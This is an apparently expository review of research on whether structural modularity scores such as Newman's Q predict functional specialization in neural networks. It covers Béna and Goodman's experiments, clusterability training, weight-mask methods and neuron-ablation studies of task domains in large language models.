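Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear. The table gives values of Q in between, along with the number of connections in each direction, for modules of two sizes.

| p | Connections each way, 25 neurons | Connections each way, 100 neurons | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 10,000 | 0 |
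| 0.25 | 156 | 2,500 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 16 | 0.498 |

Newman's rule of thumb treats a Q of 0.3 as a sign of good division, but at that score the network here still has a quarter of all possible connections between its modules. That is 156 channels in each direction for a task that needs one bit. Cutting the connections in each direction from 62 to one should greatly change what the modules can share, but it raises Q by only 0.09.

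The formula also leaves out module size. Of two networks with a Q of 0.49, one can have 6 connections between modules in each direction and the other 100, depending on how many neurons the modules have. If function depends on the number of these connections and not on their share of the total, Q cannot distinguish the two networks.

Using the normalized cut (n-cut) instead would not help. For two modules of equal total weight, Q equals (1 − n-cut)/2, so the n-cut flattens out in the same region, falling from 0.18 at p = 0.1 to 0.02 at p = 0.01.

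### Three ways to measure what a module does

Béna and Goodman measure specialization in three ways so that their conclusion does not depend on one definition. They convert each measure to the 0-to-1 score described earlier.

Probing measures what information a module holds. The researchers freeze the trained network and train a separate small network to identify one of the digits from one module's activity. Suppose this probe identifies the module's own digit 97% of the time and the other module's digit 52% of the time. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so they rescale each accuracy to make chance 0 and perfect accuracy 1, which gives 0.97 and 0.47. The difference is 0.5, and if the other module shows the reverse pattern, the network's specialization is also 0.5.

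For the ablation measure, they again freeze the network, but train one new readout to name both digits from the combined activity of both modules. They then blank out one module's activity and record how much worse the readout does on each digit.

The correlation measure uses no extra training. It compares a module's activity on pairs of inputs that share one digit, such as (3, 5) and (3, 8). If the activity is much more alike when the first digit is the same, whatever the second digit is, the module is responding to the first digit. Béna and Goodman subtract the average correlation over all pairs of inputs, because a module's activity may be similar on every input.

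All three measures showed only weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4, and they rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. The relationship is easier to see when specialization is plotted against p on a logarithmic scale instead of against Q. Specialization then falls as the connections between modules become denser. The measures could easily have disagreed, so their agreement matters. Probing detects information that a module holds but may never use, while the ablation measure detects only what the readout relies on.

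Accuracy on the task rose with p, so training favored using the extra connections. Béna and Goodman note that more connections also mean more adjustable weights, so part of the gain may not come from sharing information about the digits. Either way, training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a module for learning about the other module's image when the connections allow it.

An earlier version of the study, which Béna and Goodman posted as a preprint in 2021, shows the saturation more clearly. Its modules had 100 neurons each, and two of its three measures were different, one using a narrow bottleneck layer and the other learned weight masks. At a Q of 0.35, the modules showed little or no specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization rose only when Q went above about 0.49, which for modules of that size means fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections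 in each direction. The comparison between versions is imperfect because both module size and measures changed, but in both, most of the change in function came at Q values above those a network scientist would already call high.

Connections between modules also matter more than their number suggests, because activity travels along paths of several steps. Within a densely connected module, one incoming connection reaches a single neuron at the first step and every neuron in the module at the second, but Q counts only the direct connection. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that structural modularity therefore yields functional modularity only if multi-step paths also stay within modules. It proposes measuring the routes from inputs to outputs in networks of varying modularity to find out why the two can diverge, but does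 not yet report results.

### What specialization depends on instead

Béna and Goodman tested what besides Q might determine whether modules specialize. They varied the size of the modules, the number of connections between them and the similarity of the two digits, and repeated the sweep for several ways of wiring the inputs and outputs.

Specialization depends strongly on which images each module receives. When each module receives only its own image, information about the other image reaches it only through the connections between modules, so the number of those connections is the main influence on specialization. When both modules receive both images, specialization is much lower, and module size matters most. A large module can recognize both digits alone, so the work doesn't need to be divided. Specialization appears once the modules are too small for either to recognize both digits.

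Modules also specialized less as Béna and Goodman raised the probability that the two images showed the same digit. One digit then helps predict the other, so the two subtasks are no longer fully separate. Specialization was stronger when the subtasks were more different, with images of letters drawn from a separate set for each module. This is probably because learning to read one set helps less with reading the other.

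The wiring of the outputs also affected specialization. In the main experiment, each module had its own outputs, and the module with the largest output value determined the network's answer. Often one module ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied it with context. The deciding module then needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is a kind of division of labour that their measures don't detect. Specialization was higher when both modules fed a shared output, and higher still when each module's activity first passed through a five-neuron bottleneck.

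Q measures none of these factors, because the wiring between the two modules can be identical while the inputs, outputs and data all differ. The results also suggest that the link between structure and function is weakest in networks with shared inputs, many neurons and related tasks. Large language models fit that description better than Béna and Goodman's smallest networks do, although results from 25-neuron modules are not enough to estimate the size of the effect in large language models.

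A modular design does not guarantee specialized modules in theory either. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* analyses how simplified modules, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, learn datasets built from reusable parts. It works out what a dataset must be like for modules to specialize on those parts, and stresses that specialization is hard to achieve.

### Specialization that changes from step to step

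A structural score gives one number for a network, but a recurrent network can use the same weights to do different things at different times. Béna and Goodman measured specialization at every time step in networks whose modules received separate images and shared an output.

When the images stayed the same throughout, specialization depended on when the modules began to communicate. With many connections between modules, specialization dropped as soon as communication started and then stayed level. Béna and Goodman think this is because all the information was available from the beginning, so later communication added little. To check, they added fresh noise to the images at each step, which made continued communication useful. In densely connected networks, specialization then kept declining over time, most of all when the noise was strong.

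In the last version, each image began as pure noise and turned into a digit at a random moment. While neither digit was visible, neither module was specialized. When the first digit appeared, the first module specialized on it, and the second module, which was still receiving only noise, began to specialize on it too. Once both digits were visible, each module specialized on its own digit, and then specialization decayed. Both the switching and the decay were faster in networks with more connections between modules.

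A structural score computed from weights cannot reflect changes in specialization from step to step, because the weights stay the same. The effect of ablation would also depend on timing. Switching off the second module before the second digit appears would remove some of the network's capacity to process the first digit, while switching it off later would mostly damage processing of the second.

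### Training a network for the score itself

Béna and Goodman fixed the structure and let training fill it in. The alternative is to reward structure during training, so that the network itself can decide how to arrange its weights around the modules. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, did this with a score of their own that they call clusterability. For one weight matrix, whose rows and columns they have sorted into clusters, it is

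$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

C is the share of squared weight that falls inside clusters. In the six-neuron network from the first section, the matrix from inputs to hidden neurons has three weights of 1, one of which crosses between modules, so C is 2/3. Squaring makes large weights count for more. If the crossing weight were 0.5 instead of 1, C would be 0.89, whereas the share of unsquared weight would be 0.80.

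Unlike Q, C has no term for chance. A matrix with weights spread evenly over k clusters of equal size scores 1/k, so a C of 0.5 is poor for two clusters but good for eight. C changes smoothly with the weights, so Golechha and colleagues can add it to the training objective, and the network learns the task while concentrating its weights inside clusters.

Ordinary networks score close to chance. A network trained on CIFAR-10 reached a C of about 0.6 for two clusters, where chance is 0.5. The small language model Pythia-70m scored 0.60 for two clusters and 0.24 for four, just under the 0.25 expected by chance. After two passes through the training text with the clusterability reward, it scored 0.98 for two clusters, 0.97 for four and 0.95 for eight.

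The reward therefore raises the score, but the clusters are arbitrary. Golechha and colleagues first tried clustering neurons by their weights or by how their weights changed during training. The second method gave slightly better starting points, but the advantage did not last, so they cut each layer into consecutive blocks of equal size.

They then tested whether each cluster was necessary by turning it off with zero ablation, and whether it was sufficient by turning off all the others.

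In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with four clusters, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another for deer. A third specialized mainly in ships but also helped with airplanes and birds, and the authors speculate that it detects pointed fronts. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an early version of the work, drew a strong conclusion from results like these, reporting that the method finds clusters with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes.

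Any division of a layer into four blocks will give blocks that matter more for some classes than for others, so a modular network's blocks need to be compared with blocks of the same size in an ordinary network. In the July 2025 revision of their paper, Golechha and colleagues concluded that the clusters in their modular models were no more specialized than those in ordinary models. The reward had raised C nearly to its maximum without producing more separate functions. This is the clearest evidence so far against treating a high structural score as a sign of specialization.

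### Smaller circuits and interchangeable clusters

The modular network did have smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues extracted a circuit for each CIFAR-10 class by repeatedly deleting connections that the network did not need to recognize that class. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average, so those in the modular network were about 38% smaller. This helps a researcher who wants to trace how a network recognizes a truck, because there are fewer connections to check.

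Smaller circuits are weak evidence that the blocks have separate functions. Dividing a weight matrix into four equal blocks and pushing the weights outside them towards zero leaves about a quarter of its entries in use, so any circuit through it has fewer connections available. Circuits would probably shrink even if every block did part of every task.

Golechha and colleagues also trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around after 112. The network solved the task completely, and all its weight matrices became fully clusterable, with a C of 1. It seemed to have learned the same algorithm as an ordinary network, judging by the frequencies in its representations of the numbers. Because the task is a single operation, the clusters do not correspond to separate tasks that someone might want to remove.

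The GPT-2-small results are the most informative about removal. Golechha and colleagues trained the model further on Wikipedia text, applying the clusterability reward to its feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They then ran it with only one of four clusters active at a time, using only samples that the intact model got right. In the main text, they describe the modular model as needing only one or two clusters for most samples, while the ordinary model needed three or four for a large share, which would be a step towards specialization.

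But their appendix describes the count differently, as the number of clusters that fail on each sample when run alone. In the ordinary model, all four failed for about 30% of samples, compared with about 1% in the modular model. For many samples in the modular model only one cluster failed, which means each of the other three could handle the sample alone. On this reading the clusters had become interchangeable, so deleting one would remove very little.

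One reason may be that the clusters were never isolated from one another. C scores each matrix separately, and only the matrices in the feedforward layers were rewarded, not those in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Every layer in a transformer also reads from and adds to one shared stream of activity, so a cluster in one layer can reach any cluster in a later layer without using a connection that C would penalize.

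The paper also tests a one-billion-parameter version of the Gemma language model on chemistry questions, grouped by meaning at two levels. This test is closer to practical use, since a developer might want to remove knowledge of one branch of chemistry while keeping the rest. The clusters showed no more sign of specializing than those in an ordinary model, which is consistent with the revision's conclusion.

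*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) used clusterability training as a baseline and reports that it reduced accuracy and failed to produce clusters with meaningful roles. Golechha and colleagues had found no loss of performance on their own tasks, but the two studies agree on the lack of specialization. The 2026 paper proposes that groups of neurons should instead compete for inputs during training, so that each input activates only a few groups. It reports that this keeps accuracy close to normal and produces groups whose activity correlates with image classes. Competition influences which inputs each group handles, whereas a clusterability reward affects only where the weights are.

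### Replies from the structural view

Defenders of structural scores can object that these are toy tasks. The networks in Béna and Goodman's study have 50 neurons, and their modules could only have divided up two copies of the same skill, reading a digit. A module that can read one image can nearly read the other, so training creates little pressure for them to specialize. Béna and Goodman accept that a simple setup might prevent specialization that would appear elsewhere, and their results with letters fit that. In the 2021 preprint they also list the one-bit task as a limitation. But the setup was also chosen to make specialization easy, with independent digits, separate images and almost nothing to share. Golechha and colleagues found no extra specialization in language models either, though these were small by current standards.

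A second objection is that both studies imposed the module boundaries. Béna and Goodman wired the modules in advance, and Golechha and colleagues cut layers into consecutive blocks. The structural view concerns boundaries that training produces without anyone choosing them, which may follow the structure of the task. Patil and colleagues found support for this, since pruning their networks usually recovered the subtasks they had designed. Hod and colleagues found that clusters in ordinary image classifiers tend to matter more than random groups.

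This objection supports using clustering to find candidates for ablation, but it does little to support the scores. Q and the n-cut don't show whether the task or the researcher created an unfamiliar network's boundaries. Filan and colleagues had already lowered the n-cut of digit networks by strengthening connections within random groups before training. To tell where the boundaries came from, a researcher would need to know how the network's developers trained it or test the function directly.

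Another reply is that weak specialization on Béna and Goodman's ablation measure does not prove that deleting a module would fail to remove its function. The measure appears to blank out a module's activity only after the modules have communicated, when the second module may already hold information about the first digit. If each module sees only one image, switching off the first module from the beginning must remove the ability to read the first image, however many connections there are, because no other part of the network sees it. The reply is sound for separate images, although deleting the first module also removes the parity bit that the second one needs. It does not apply to shared images, because the second module sees both digits and may go on reading both if it is large enough.

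The best reply is that specialization did rise with Q. The 2021 preprint describes the rise as monotonic, so a higher Q never came with less specialization. For networks of the same design, Q and p determine each other exactly, so Q ranks them correctly. On this account, the mistake is using 0.3 or 0.4 as a threshold, and a researcher could rescale Q to spread out the values near the maximum.

Rescaling would help with networks that differ only in p, but researchers rarely have such networks to compare. Changing the module size alters the number of connections at the same Q, and sharing the inputs lowers specialization without changing Q, so a network with a higher score is not necessarily more specialized. In Béna and Goodman's networks, a difference of 0.01 in Q near the maximum can be the difference between six connections and one, but differences that small are hard to trust in trained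 networks, where the scores are estimates that depend on a clustering algorithm and on many small weights that are never exactly zero.

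## The case for finding modules by their task

A structural score describes a whole network, but a developer usually wants to remove one particular ability. That suggests choosing the function first, finding the parts of the network that carry it, and deleting them to see whether the function disappears and the others survive. The search relies on how the network behaves on examples of the task, so it needs no structural score. The parts don't have to form a densely connected cluster, and they may lie in many layers.

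Unlike clustering by weights, this approach requires examples of the function and of everything that should survive its removal, and it misses functions that nobody thought to list. The reasoning can also be circular. Deleting the parts that matter most to a task will harm that task, so the effect on other tasks is more informative.

### Learning which weights a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed this approach for individual weights. They train a network as usual, freeze its weights, and then look for the ones that a given task needs:

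1. Pick a target task, such as one of two operations the network has learned.
2. Give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Use these probabilities to draw masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that keep some weights and delete the others, and run the masked network on the target task.
4. Adjust the probabilities to improve accuracy on the task, with a penalty that pushes all of them down, so that only weights the task needs stay likely to survive.
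5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half.

The masks contain only zeros and ones because fractional values could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, which makes different tasks seem to share more weights than they do, and if it is too strong, the mask deletes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty by training a mask on all the tasks together, raising the penalty until accuracy suffered and then lowering it again. The resulting masks are stable. When the researchers trained two masks separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes, both masks kept, on average, 93% of the weights that either kept.

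One reason to look for modules among weights instead of neurons is that two tasks can share a neuron without sharing any weights. Suppose a neuron receives its input for task A through one weight and its input for task B through another, and passes the results on through separate outgoing weights. The neuron then does little more than pass along signals for both tasks. Ablating it harms both, but deleting only the weights used for task A leaves task B intact. If this is common, methods that cluster or ablate whole neurons will miss modules that exist among the weights.

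A module found this way is sufficient for its task by design, because the masked network performs the task with everything else deleted. To test whether the module is also necessary, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, deleting the weights it kept and restoring the rest. Accuracy on the target task should then drop sharply while accuracy on the other tasks stays about the same. The test works only for modules that share no weights, because inverting a mask also deletes any weights that other tasks use.

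### Same operation, separate weights

Csordás and colleagues compared two tasks. In double addition, the network receives four numbers below 100 and computes a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own input and output neurons, but the operation is the same, so a network could in principle learn addition once and reuse it. In the other task, the network receives one pair of numbers and a signal to add or multiply them. The two operations differ but use the same input and output neurons.

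They trained both feedforward networks, in which activity passes through the layers once, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a stored state. The table gives average accuracy after they inverted each mask. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Tasks | Network | Deleted weights | Accuracy on deleted task | Accuracy on other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two additions | LSTM | a + b | 2% | 100% |
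| Two additions | LSTM | c + d | 2% | 99% |
| Two additions | Feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Two additions | Feedforward | c + d | 21% | 92% |
| Addition and multiplication | LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| Addition and multiplication | LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Addition and multiplication | Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Addition and multiplication | Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |

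In the LSTM, deleting either of the two additions leaves the other almost intact, which is a double dissociation. But when the two operations are addition and multiplication, deleting either one destroys both. In the feedforward network, deleting addition only partly damages multiplication, while deleting multiplication destroys addition, perhaps because multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights.

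The networks learned the same function twice in separate weights but entangled two different functions, the reverse of what one would expect if networks had one module per function. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where a task's inputs and outputs are than on what the task computes. Similarly, Béna and Goodman's networks specialized far more when each module received its own image. Duplication also makes removal harder, because a developer who located addition using only examples of a + b and deleted it would leave a network that still adds c and d.

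A further experiment weakens even the clean result. When Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks only in the hidden layers and kept all the input and output weights, the networks scored around 90% on both additions, including the one whose hidden weights were removed. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each do the addition, and that the mask had kept only one of them. When they instead limited the input and output layers to the weights kept by a mask for the full task, accuracy on the deleted addition fell to 16% in the LSTM and 7% in the feedforward network. But in the feedforward network, accuracy on the other addition also fell, to 62%.

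Much of the near-perfect separation in the table therefore comes from the outermost layers, where each pair of numbers has its own weights. Deleting a pair's input weights keeps those numbers out of the network, even if the remaining weights could still process them. Language models have no separate input neurons for the abilities a developer might want to remove, so addition and multiplication, which share inputs and outputs, are a better guide to language models.

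### Removing one class from an image classifier

Csordás and colleagues also tried to remove single classes from networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes as a control. Then they trained another on nine classes, so that the penalty would delete weights that only the tenth needed. They used the control mask for the output layer, so the network could still predict the tenth class if the earlier layers recognized it.

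In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%. In ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier, it fell by almost 100% for some classes. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. These results are much closer to what a developer wants than those of Hod and colleagues, whose clusters were significantly class-specific in only two of 20 cases.

The two studies used different networks, and their methods also differ in a way that favours masks. Clustering doesn't use the classes, while Csordás and colleagues trained each mask to preserve performance on the other nine. Selective damage from a mask is therefore weaker evidence that the network had a module for the class. The training doesn't penalize a mask for classifying an airplane as a bird, so it may have settled on a subnetwork that didn't have to distinguish the two. The errors fit this explanation.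 Without the weights exclusive to airplanes, the network classified airplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against a blue background, and deleting the weights for either cats or dogs improved performance on the other. Optimization can find a selective deletion even where the network has no natural boundary around the class, though a developer who only wants the class removed might not mind.

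The amount of class-specific weight also depends on training. In small networks trained with dropout, the loss on the missing class was 30 to 40% larger than in networks trained without it.

The weights a mask selects also depend on the examples used to define the task. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers on school mathematics problems of varying difficulty, such as differentiation and sorting, then trained masks on only the easy problems. With these masks applied, accuracy on the hard problems fell consistently, although the same rules apply to both and the unmasked networks had learned both. The networks had evidently dedicated some weights to harder problems. A developer who used only easy examples to find and remove the weights for differentiation would therefore leave those weights in place.

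### Whether a mask finds a function or creates one

A mask has one adjustable entry for every weight in the network, so training it is a powerful form of learning even though the weights stay frozen. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou and colleagues showed that a trained mask can get a network with random weights to perform a task well above chance. That network had no module for the task before they trained the mask. Training a mask on a trained network might likewise create a new way of doing the task instead of finding the one the network already uses.

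Csordás and colleagues tested whether the trained masks had created a new computation by applying them to only the early or only the late layers and leaving the others whole. If a mask had created a new computation, the masked half should no longer work with the original half. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large feedforward network doing double addition with its early layers masked, and a smaller version behaved like the rest. The researchers suspect that the large network combined several parallel pathways and that masking half of the layers cut some of them in two.

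They also checked that the method can detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights for one addition over those for the other, so that the hidden layers could no longer distinguish the two. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers, so the low sharing in ordinary networks is probably real. These checks make it unlikely that the modules are an artifact of the masks, but they don't rule out other, equally good subnetworks for the same task.

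### Keeping a subnetwork instead of deleting it

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* describes a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, trained to compute five rules at once from two seven-bit numbers a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). To find the weights for a rule, the researchers set one weight at a time to zero and measured the average squared change in that rule's output. They kept the quarter of the weights in each matrix with the largest effect, except any with almost no effect, and deleted everything else in the network apart from the biases.

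These subnetworks kept much of the accuracy on their own rules and lost accuracy on the others. The researchers found the same pattern with logical rules, with pairs of digit images and in a small transformer. But this tests only whether a subnetwork can apply its own rule without the rest of the network. They did not delete the subnetwork for addition and check whether the rest of the network could still multiply.

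The loss of accuracy on the other rules also follows from the design. Each rule has its own output neurons. A weight leading to the output for multiplication cannot affect the output for addition, so it scores zero for addition and never enters the addition subnetwork. Without those weights, the multiplication output is the same for every input. This would happen even if every hidden neuron served all five rules equally. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the hidden layers specialize.

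The researchers have a better measure of that, a score they call M, which shows how far the importance of each weight is concentrated on one rule:

$$M = \frac{\sum_q a_q z_q}{\sum_q a_q}, \qquad z_q = \frac{\sum_r p_{r,q}^2 - 1/R}{1 - 1/R}$$

Here a_q is the total importance of weight q over all R rules, and p_{r,q} is rule r's share of that total. The total includes only rules that selected the weight, and the importance for each rule is rescaled for the size of that rule's output. With five rules, z is 1 for a weight that matters to only one rule, 0.375 for a weight that matters equally to two, and 0 for a weight that matters equally to all five.

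At the end of training, M in the deepest hidden block was 0.277 without an L1 penalty on the weights, 0.481 with a weak penalty and 0.883 with a stronger one. It levelled off at 0.874 when the researchers doubled the penalty again. The first block stayed much less specialized. Its weights tended to serve several rules, so deleting one rule's subnetwork there would probably damage others.

Computing M requires knowing how much removing each weight would change the output for each task, so M is not a structural score. For the values above, the researchers estimated these changes from gradients instead of ablating the weights one by one. They used the same importance values to select each subnetwork's weights, so M cannot serve as independent evidence that the subnetworks are selective. An independent check would compare M with the effect of keeping or deleting whole subnetworks. The study measures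 this effect with the specialization margin, which is a subnetwork's accuracy on its own rule minus its average accuracy on the other four, both relative to the full network. But the researchers report the margin only for a separate experiment, in which the penalty stayed fixed and one rule at a time counted five times as much in training. They report no values of M for those networks, so whether M predicts selectivity is unknown.

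The margins were modest, at about 0.16 to 0.19 when the favoured rule was multiplication or a(a + b), and much lower when it was a² or b². These margins are hard to interpret because the researchers measured accuracy bit by bit, so even a constant answer gets many bits right. The researchers also warn in the supplement that a small overlap between two subnetworks does not guarantee that keeping one will impair the other task.

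The study's best evidence comes from reusing the subnetworks. The researchers fed the output of the addition subnetwork, together with a, into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b), without retraining. In networks trained with the stronger penalties, this was at least as accurate as the full network on that rule. The subnetworks evidently still perform their operations when their inputs come from a new source. This supports the idea that a function can be extracted, but a developer who wants to delete it needs to know what the rest of the network can do without it.

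### Forty-six tasks in six language models

The largest test of the task-based view is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its 46 tasks fall into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: eight tasks on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

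Each task consists of matched pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers recorded every feedforward neuron's activity on both prompts. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity by the gradient, which estimates how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes when the neuron's activity changes. A neuron gets a high score only if it responds to the differing detail and the answer depends on that response. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of positively scoring neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

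On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of the neurons in their combined sets, while two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps largely recovered the four domains. The neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, not in separate regions of the model.

The researchers then ablated the neurons for one task and measured accuracy on a different one. They used counterfactual ablation, which replaces each neuron's activity with its activity on the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. All six models showed this pattern. The next table gives the average drops.

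| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The researchers measured damage in both directions, so the results amount to a double dissociation between domains, clearest for language and formal reasoning. Every set of neurons in a model is the same size, so the sets from other domains also control for the number ablated. But for social reasoning, the difference between the domain's own tasks and the others was not statistically significant in either direction.

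The overall average drop of 25.9 points also somewhat overstates the result, because formal reasoning has the largest effect and accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also near-duplicates, such as the same additions written in digits and in words.

### How well the result holds up

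Prompts in the same domain use similar words, so the neurons might respond to the topic rather than the reasoning. The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2-small, which represents the meanings of words but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Its neurons still overlapped 2.67 times as much within domains as across them, but mostly because of language, the one domain in which GPT-2 performs well. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely significant. The modular pattern therefore seems to depend on a model's ability to do the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the larger models in size and training.

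Clustering by neuron overlap recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clustering by sentence embeddings of the prompts, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after adjusting for similarity in these embeddings, but less strongly than after adjusting for word overlap. Similarity in meaning therefore explains some, but not all, of the link between domain and neuron overlap.

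The type of ablation makes a much bigger difference. Counterfactual ablation supplies activity that points to the wrong answer, so it can push the model toward that answer as well as remove information. The researchers compared it with mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models. In each cell, the first number is the drop on other tasks in the same domain and the second is the drop on tasks in other domains.

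| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage is selective under all three methods, which supports the claim that the domains use different neurons. But mean and zero ablation are closer to deletion, and neither causes a drop of more than 8.5 points. Deleting the neurons that matter most for one formal task would leave the model able to do most of the others.

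Counterfactual ablation also misses neurons that a task always needs but whose activity is the same for both prompts. For example, a neuron might become active whenever a prompt contains arithmetic, and every sum might depend on it. If its activity is the same for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, replacing one value with the other changes nothing, and the method that selects neurons also gives it a score of zero. The domain-specific sets therefore leave out such neurons, some of which could serve several domains. The small losses across domains under mean and zero ablation show only that the selected neurons are not widely shared.

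Ablating more neurons to remove more of the function makes the ablation less selective. The researchers varied the fraction of neurons ablated in Qwen2.5-32B, using counterfactual ablation and weighting the domains equally. With 0.1% of neurons, the drop was 18.3 points within domains and 2.0 across them. With 1% it was 29.0 and 6.2, and with 5% it was 43.0 and 16.6, so the ratio between the two fell from 9 to 2.6. The researchers think this is because the neurons with the strongest effects are the most specialized, so ablating a larger fraction includes neurons that many tasks use.

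The researchers also asked the same model an everyday question about how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Zeroing the top 5% of language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact. This is a double dissociation, but it comes from a single question.

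### Arithmetic, aphasia and theory of mind

Other language-model studies from 2026 give mixed results. The one that agrees most with the 46-task study is *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* by Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), who extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models with up to eight billion parameters. For each circuit, they kept the 2.5% of edges with the largest estimated effect on the task. Edges are the connections that carry information between attention heads and feedforward layers.

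The circuits for arithmetic and for grammar overlapped little, and neither could perform the other's task. The circuits depended more on the ability involved than on surface form. Calculating 2 * 1 + 3 used similar circuits whether the expression appeared in digits or words, but spelling out the expression without calculating it used a different one. Finding the first operation in an arithmetic expression and finding the head word in a short sentence both require working out a structure, yet neither task's circuit could replace the other's. The broad pattern held when Kisako and colleagues used larger circuits or let circuit size vary by task.

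Like the five-rule study, though, this is a test of sufficiency. Kisako and colleagues ran a task with only another task's circuit working normally, and replaced the activity on all other edges with activity from a matched prompt that had a different answer. Failure shows that the grammar circuit alone cannot do arithmetic, but not that arithmetic would survive without the grammar circuit. Suppose each circuit has 100 edges and they share five, which both tasks need in order to read the prompt. The overlap is only 5 out of 195 edges, or 2.6%, and neither circuit can perform the other's task, but deleting either one would break both tasks. Kisako and colleagues also note that a few shared edges may matter a lot to several tasks, so low overlap need not mean independence.

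Within language, the separation is less clear. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Broca's aphasia makes speech fragmented, and Wernicke's aphasia leaves it fluent but makes it incoherent. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia. They then asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and zeroed heads until the classifier recognized the target type of speech.

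In seven models, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, prompt and target, and human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers. The best method that learned masks from the transcripts, following Csordás and colleagues, succeeded in ten. Small sets of heads can therefore produce specific kinds of breakdown. But the sets for different types of aphasia overlapped significantly, and the researchers describe the underlying functions as densely entangled. Producing one kind of error is also a weaker result than removing one function, because the search scores a set of heads by the errors it causes and not by the abilities it spares.

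Social reasoning was the weakest case in the 46-task study. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this. They asked whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind (attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to people) and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). To locate theory-of-mind units, they compared activity on stories that require theory of mind with activity on similar stories that do not, and kept the units that differed most. This method, a standard one in brain imaging, selects units by how they respond, not by their effect on the answer.

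Tsvilodub and colleagues report causal evidence that these units support theory of mind. An earlier study, which used far fewer stories, had found little such evidence. They also found suggestive evidence that pragmatic reasoning uses the same mechanisms. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.68. If the mechanisms are shared, removing a theory-of-mind module would also make the model worse at understanding hints and irony.

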